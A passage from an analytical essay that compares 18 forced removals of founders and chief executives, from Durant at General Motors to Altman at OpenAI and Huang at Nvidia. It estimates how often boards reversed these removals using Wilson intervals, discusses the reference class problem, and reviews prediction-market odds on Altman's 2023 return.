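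| Collective exit | Staff or customers are hard to replace, want the leader back, can see how many others agree and have somewhere to go | Supporters are few, easily replaced or unable to organise, or the staff side with the board |
| The board's expected losses | The reaction is much worse than the directors had planned for, and a return would stop it | The directors prepared for a revolt, or value the removal more than anything they stand to lose |

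Several of these conditions tend to occur together. Investors often believe in the same leaders as the staff, and a founder with many votes may also have the support of both. The most useful cases for testing the explanations are therefore those where they imply different outcomes. For example, when a founder has the votes but the staff want a new leader, the founder should return if votes are decisive, but not if the threat of staff departures is.

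## Where OpenAI falls when the cases are compared

Travis Kalanick was close to being such a founder. In 2017 he and his allies held most of Uber's votes, employees had protested about how he ran the company, and he never got his job back. His case fits the view that supporters matter more than votes, but one case is weak evidence. The table lists it with 17 other removals, ordered by date. An exit threat here means that staff, customers or donors were leaving or threatening to leave in large numbers, and had somewhere to go.

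| Case | Founder | Chief executive | How it happened | Voting control | Organisation | Reasons public | Successor ready | Exit threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durant, General Motors, 1910 | Yes | In effect | Deal with banks | No | In trouble | Yes | Banks took charge | No | Later return (1916) |
| Durant, General Motors, 1920 | Yes | Yes | Resigned | No | In trouble | Partly | Yes | No | Held |
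| Jobs, Apple, 1985 | Yes | No | Board decision | No | In trouble | Partly | Already in post | No | Later return (1997) |
| Fuller, Habitat, 2005 | Yes | Yes | Board vote | No shares exist | Growing | Yes | Interim | Weak | Held |
| Dorsey, Twitter, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Board vote | No | Growing | No | Yes | No | Later return (2015) |
| Klaassen, Allegro, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Board vote | Signed away | Unclear | No | Yes | No | Held |
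| Sullivan, Virginia, 2012 | No | Yes | Resigned | No shares exist | Stable | Vague | Interim | Weak | Reinstated (16 days) |
| Zimmer, Men's Wearhouse, 2013 | Yes | No | Board vote | No | Stable | Yes | Already in post | Weak | Held |
| Charney, American Apparel, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Board vote | No | In trouble | Yes | Interim | No | Held |
| Demoulas, Market Basket, 2014 | No (heir) | Yes | Board vote | No | Growing | Partly | Yes | Customers | Reinstated (65 days) |
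| Conrad, Zenefits, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Resigned | Most board seats | In trouble | Yes | Yes | No | Held |
| Kalanick, Uber, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Resigned | Yes, with allies | Growing | Yes | No | No | Held |
| Neumann, WeWork, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Resigned | Yes | In trouble | Yes | Yes | No | Held |
| Foley, Peloton, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Resigned | Yes, with allies | In trouble | Yes | Yes | No | Held |
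| O'Keefe, Project Veritas, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No shares exist | Unclear | Yes | No | Followers and donors | Held |
| Altman, OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Board vote | No votes over the board | Growing | Vague | Interim | Staff | Reinstated (5 days) |
| Demoulas, Market Basket, 2025 | No (heir) | Yes | Board vote | No | Growing | Yes | Interim | Weak | Held |
| Huang, Nvidia, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Resigned | No | Growing | In the press | Interim | No | Reinstated (11 days) |

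William Durant and Arthur T. Demoulas each appear twice, so these are 18 removals of 16 people. Matthew Salzberg of Blue Apron and Ben Silbermann of Pinterest are excluded because it is doubtful that anyone forced them out.

Many of the entries are judgement calls. Uber was growing fast in 2017 but was also in the middle of several scandals. Newspapers had described Jensen Huang's conduct in detail, although Nvidia's announcement gave no reason for his departure. Jack Dorsey's second exit from Twitter, in 2021, could also have been included. The Secretariat's *Power Shift At The Top* reports that some people think he chose to go and others think he had little say. The hedge fund Elliott Management had bought a large stake in 2020 and campaigned for changes, including a new chief executive. Treating that exit as forced would add one more removal that has held.

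### Why the usual comparisons fit poorly

Steve Jobs, the person commentators most often compared with Altman, wasn't Apple's chief executive in 1985. Even Aran and Pollman, who study founders' control closely, mistakenly write that Apple ousted him "from the CEO position". Apple's profits were falling, the man who took over Jobs's authority was already running the company, and only five employees left with him. Jobs and Altman were both famous founders who lost a fight with a board, but their cases have little else in common in the table.

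Kalanick and Adam Neumann were both founder chief executives, but neither man's board dismissed him against his will. Investors with about 40 per cent of the votes persuaded Kalanick to resign, and Neumann voted for his own removal. Both men also had voting power, which Altman lacked. Their cases are more useful for understanding why a founder would give up than for predicting whether a board will back down.

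Dorsey's removal in 2008 is a better match. He was a founder and chief executive, the board dismissed him, he lacked the votes to stop it, and Twitter was growing quickly. Yet he was out of the top job for almost seven years. Twitter's directors had another founder, Evan Williams, ready to take over, and the staff did not threaten to leave with Dorsey. Because the two cases are otherwise so similar, these differences may explain why Altman was back in five days. But the companies also differed in ways the table leaves out. For instance, Twitter in 2008 was a small start-up and didn't depend on one supplier for most of its computing.

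### Counting the reinstatements

How often boards reversed these removals depends on which removals are counted, so the table below uses four definitions. The seven contested board dismissals are two of Demoulas and one each of Altman, Millard Fuller, Eldon Klaassen, George Zimmer and Dov Charney. In each, the directors formally dismissed the leader, and the leader or his supporters then opposed the decision.

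| Removals included | Reinstated | Share | 95 per cent interval | Without Altman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forced exits | 4 of 18 | 22% | 9% to 45% | 3 of 17 |
| Founders who ran the organisation | 2 of 13 | 15% | 4% to 42% | 1 of 12 |
| Contested board dismissals | 2 of 7 | 29% | 8% to 64% | 1 of 6 |
| Contested board dismissals with a mass exit threat | 2 of 2 | 100% | 34% to 100% | 1 of 1 |

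The last column matters for judging whether Altman's return was unusual, because his own case shouldn't count as evidence of what normally happens. Among the other founders who ran their organisations, only Huang got the job back quickly, and his return came three years after Altman's.

The intervals show how much the small numbers could mislead through chance alone. They use a method that the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, which keeps every underlying rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. Take the founders, with two reinstatements in 13. If the true rate were 42 per cent, 13 removals would produce about 5.5 reinstatements on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of about 1.8. Two is 3.5 below that average, or 1.96 standard deviations, which is the conventional limit for a 95 per cent interval. Any higher rate would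 make a result of two too surprising, so the interval stops there. The same test from the other side gives the lower end of 4 per cent. For x reinstatements among n removals, the two ends are the values of p that solve

(x/n − p)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n.

Adding two more cases hardly changes the result. Elon Musk at X.com and John Schnatter at Papa John's were also founder chief executives who lost the job and stayed out. With them included, the founder returned in two of 15 cases, or 13 per cent, with an interval of roughly 4 to 38 per cent.

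The definition with the highest rate is also the most sensitive to which cases are included. Many of James O'Keefe's followers and donors left Project Veritas for the new group he started, but the two counts of contested board dismissals leave him out because the board denied having fired him. If his case belongs with Altman's and the first Market Basket revolt, the count becomes two in three, with an interval of 21 to 94 per cent. In the second Market Basket campaign, Demoulas's allies called for a boycott in 2025, but too few people responded for it to count as a mass exit threat. Leaving out weak revolts like this one will tend to leave out the ones that failed.

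Seven of the 18 removals, or 39 per cent, ended in a return if later returns are counted as well as reinstatements, with an interval of 20 to 61 per cent. Of the 14 removals that boards did not quickly reverse, nine are more than ten years old, and three of those nine led to a later return. The figure could still rise, because the founders or heirs in the other five cases have had less time to return.

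These intervals assume that the cases resemble random draws from a larger group, but the cases were hand-picked. Market Basket in 2014 and the University of Virginia are included largely because their revolts were large, successful and well documented. Kalanick, Neumann, Parker Conrad and John Foley are included because legal scholars wanted examples of powerful founders who had left. The 22 per cent therefore describes these 18 cases and is not an estimate of what will happen to the next founder a board dismisses.

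### The cases that go missing

Other people's lists have similar problems. On 18 November 2023, the day after Altman's dismissal, the X account World of Statistics posted a list of founders "who were fired from their own businesses". NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, and other outlets turned it into articles. Marketing Mind reproduces ten names from it: Altman, Jobs, Dorsey, Noah Glass of Twitter, Kalanick, Andrew Mason of Groupon, Jerry Yang of Yahoo, David Neeleman of JetBlue, Rob Kalin of Etsy, and Charney.

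Unlike Altman, none of the other nine founders was back within weeks, but at least two, Jobs and Dorsey, ran their companies again years later. Two in nine probably overstates how often removed founders return, because a founder's return can make the removal better known. Jobs would have been well known for the Macintosh anyway, but he became far more famous after he went back to Apple, and his return is a large part of why people still discuss his removal.

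Directors who remember only the famous successes will also be too optimistic about bringing back a former leader. MIT Sloan Management Review gives the example of Howard Schultz, who returned to Starbucks after eight years away and whose return was followed by a more than threefold rise in its share price. But Paul Allaire returned to Xerox in 2000 and left the following year, with the shares 60 per cent lower.

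Some disputes never become removals because the directors give up in private. OpenAI's could easily have been one of them. Ilya Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year, but did nothing while most directors were friendly with Altman. If the board's membership had not changed, outsiders might never have learned that a director wanted Altman gone.

The effect on a count can be large. Suppose 100 boards privately decide that the founder should go. In 40 cases, the founder threatens to take the staff along and the directors drop the idea. The other 60 boards go ahead, and six later reverse the decision. Of the 54 removals that hold, the companies present half as voluntary departures. An outsider would then see 33 removals, six of them reversed, a rate of 18 per cent. With the 27 hidden removals included, the rate is 10 per cent. A list of removals would also leave out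 the 40 dropped attempts. Counting those, founders got their way in 46 of the 100 disputes.

Nobody knows the real proportions. The example suggests that removals could usually hold even if founders would often win a fight with their board, because a board that expects to lose has good reason not to attempt a removal.

### What the four reinstatements had in common

Altman, Huang, Demoulas and Teresa Sullivan of the University of Virginia all ran organisations that weren't in trouble. Seven of the 18 removals took place at organisations that clearly were, and none ended in a reinstatement. This may be because fewer people want the old leader back when a company is doing badly, and investors have less reason to think the removal will cost them money.

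The pattern could also be a coincidence. If an organisation's condition had no effect, all four reinstatements would still fall among the other 11 cases about 11 per cent of the time (11/18 × 10/17 × 9/16 × 8/15). With eight characteristics compared, it would not be surprising if at least one matched the reinstatements this closely by chance. A healthy organisation is also not enough to get a founder reinstated. Dorsey, Fuller and, in 2025, Demoulas all lost their jobs at growing organisations, and their boards did not reverse the decisions.

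None of the four founders who returned within weeks had voting control, whereas four who stayed out had most of the votes or board seats, alone or with allies. Founders with that much power seldom lose their jobs unless investors, lenders or regulators have also turned against them, so the comparison doesn't mean that votes hurt a founder's chances of returning.

Huang's case is the main obstacle to explaining reinstatements by threats to leave. Until November 2026, a mass exit threat looked like the best explanation for the two fastest-moving revolts at companies, OpenAI and Market Basket. Then Nvidia's board took Huang back in eleven days without its staff publicly threatening to resign. Investors had lost a great deal of money, and the president of the United States had joined the campaign. The explanation can be broadened to cover any case where somebody was imposing large losses that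 the leader's return would stop. But that version came after Huang's return, so his case can't test it.

It doesn't fit Virginia very well either, because the governor's threat to ask every board member to resign explains the speed of the reversal there better than the anger of professors and donors does.

O'Keefe's removal is the exception in the other direction. The board did not take him back, even though his supporters left in large numbers. They were already following him to his new organisation, whereas OpenAI's employees were still willing to stay if the board met their demands, so their threat to leave could change its decision.

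The lack of a permanent successor seems to help a removed leader return, but it doesn't decide the outcome. Virginia had named only an interim president, and OpenAI and Nvidia had interim chief executives. American Apparel, Habitat for Humanity and Market Basket in 2025 also had interim chief executives, and those removals held. In 2014, Market Basket's board had two outsiders in place as replacements, and the removal still failed.

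Secrecy about the reasons also fails as a general explanation. OpenAI's and Virginia's directors gave vague accounts and soon lost control of events, but the Demoulas family feud was well known in New England, and newspapers had reported what Huang had done.

The two Market Basket removals are the most informative pair because they involved the same chief executive and the same company. The board lost in 2014, when customers deserted the stores, but won in 2025, when they kept shopping. This supports the idea that a costly revolt can force a return, although the board was also much better prepared in 2025.

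### Choosing a group for Altman

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a small team on a school textbook about judgement and decision-making. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls asking everyone to write down how long the draft would take, and the answers centred on two years. He then asked one of them, Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight more years, but Fox's own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's because he hadn't connected what he knew about other teams with his own.

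The team first forecast from the details of its own plan, a method Kahneman calls the inside view. Forecasters taking the outside view start from what happened in similar cases, then adjust for what is special about this one. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) argues that decision-makers too readily treat their problems as unique, so they neglect past results and forecast too optimistically.

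OpenAI's directors seem to have taken the inside view when they predicted a "seamless transition" under Mira Murati. The outside view might also have reassured them, because none of the table's 11 earlier removals of founders who ran their organisations ended in a reinstatement. A director who had studied those cases carefully could have concluded that founders protest and then leave.

Kahneman's advice comes with a condition, which is that the outside view helps "if the reference class is properly chosen". On Monday 20 November 2023, with the staff letter already public, a forecaster could have put Altman in any of these groups of earlier cases from the table:

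| Group | Reinstated before Altman |
|---|---|
| Founders who ran their organisations | 0 of 11 |
| Leaders whose boards answered to no shareholders or outside authority | 0 of 2 |
| Leaders of organisations not clearly in trouble | 2 of 8 |
| Leaders whose contested dismissal brought a mass exit threat | 1 of 1 |

Altman belonged to all four groups, and their rates run from zero to 100 per cent. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That is sensible for insurers, who have records of thousands of drivers of the same age, but the narrowest class here contains only one company, a supermarket chain, which is too few for a reliable rate. The broader classes leave out the staff letter, the most important news of the weekend.

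Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief as well as those who define it as a frequency. A forecaster who says "40 per cent" has to base that belief on something, and different descriptions of the case will support different numbers. In his view, accounts of probability that escape the problem do so by placing so few limits on belief that they give no guidance.

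Hájek proposes treating every probability as relative to a condition. There are then two different chances of a return, one given that the leader is a founder and one given that the staff are threatening to leave, and they can be far apart without contradiction. He accepts that this leaves the practical question open, because anyone who has to act must still decide which condition to use.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small when someone is making predictions about many individuals at once. The same tools can't solve it for one individual. Researchers with data on several thousand removals could check whether their forecasts were right on average for founders, for nonprofit boards and for companies facing revolts, but they still couldn't give a uniquely correct probability that Altman's removal would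 hold.

Whether Altman's return counts as typical also depends on the comparison group. It was very unusual for a founder. The table has only one earlier case of a leader whose dismissal was driving away most of the organisation's staff or customers, and that leader also returned.

### What traders expected at the time

Several websites let people bet on Altman's return. The largest published record is from Polymarket, where traders use cryptocurrency. Its contract paid $1 if he was chief executive again by 31 December 2023, so a price of 10 cents implied a chance of about 10 per cent. Kalshi, an American exchange, ran a similar market on who would be OpenAI's next chief executive.

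| Time (United States) | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Night of Sunday 19 November | 10% | |
| Midday, Monday 20 November | 18% | |
| Monday afternoon | 48% to 53% | |
| Late Monday evening | 55% | about 60% |
| Morning, Tuesday 21 November | | about 60% |
| Late Tuesday afternoon | | 78% |

The price had been much higher earlier on Sunday. Fortune (2023) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told employees on Saturday night that the company was "optimistic" about getting Altman back. CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023) reported that the price fell on Sunday when news came out that Emmett Shear had the job. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) reported that it recovered through Monday, as most of the staff demanded that the directors resign.

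The rise from 10 to 55 per cent moved the odds of Altman's return from 1:9 to 11:9, so traders treated Monday's news as about 11 times as likely if he was coming back as if he wasn't. Taking the outside view here means starting with a low estimate and then adjusting it to the evidence. The traders' estimate moved this way, although nobody knows how many of them had earlier founders in mind.

Even late on Monday, many traders expected a slower return. A separate, more thinly traded Polymarket contract gave Shear a 68 per cent chance of being chief executive at the end of the week. If both that price and the 55 per cent price on Altman's return were right, there was at least a 23 per cent chance (68 plus 55 minus 100) that Shear would last the week and Altman would come back later in the year. OpenAI announced the agreement to bring Altman back about a day later.

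Kalshi's traders grew more confident on Tuesday that Altman would return. Gutierrez and O'Malley, in *Betting on Sam Altman*, recorded a rise from 59 per cent in the morning to 78 per cent by late afternoon. Kalshi's own newsletter, *But can they predict which board members will survive the coming purge?*, gives a peak of 88 per cent and a closing price of 76. It also says that the return was "already a foregone conclusion" for Kalshi's traders, which is hard to reconcile with the market's prices. A price of 60 cents implied a 40 per cent chance that he wouldn't return. Kalshi makes its money from trading and had an interest in making its market look accurate.

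These were small markets. Struct's *Sam back as CEO of OpenAI* shows that only 225 traders ever used the Polymarket contract, with a total volume of $367,000. CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023) reports that one of them held a winning position worth almost $45,000. A single trader with strong opinions could therefore probably have moved the price by several cents.

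Manifold, where people bet with play money, had opened a market on Altman's job in September, two months before anyone outside the company had reason to worry about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Multiple Alt-ernatives* describes how the price collapsed when the board dismissed him, recovered during the first attempt to bring him back, fell again when that failed and rose with the second attempt. On Manifold's own site, the price was steady until the day of the dismissal. A copy of the graph seemed to show it falling from October, as though traders had sensed trouble, but the writer attributed the apparent decline to a software fault.

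Altman's return doesn't prove that traders were unreasonable to put its chance at 10 per cent on Sunday night. Shear had just taken the job, the directors had told the staff that they stood by their decision, and the staff had not yet sent their letter. If such prices are accurate, about ten of every hundred returns priced at 10 cents should happen. Checking this would require many contracts on dismissed chief executives.
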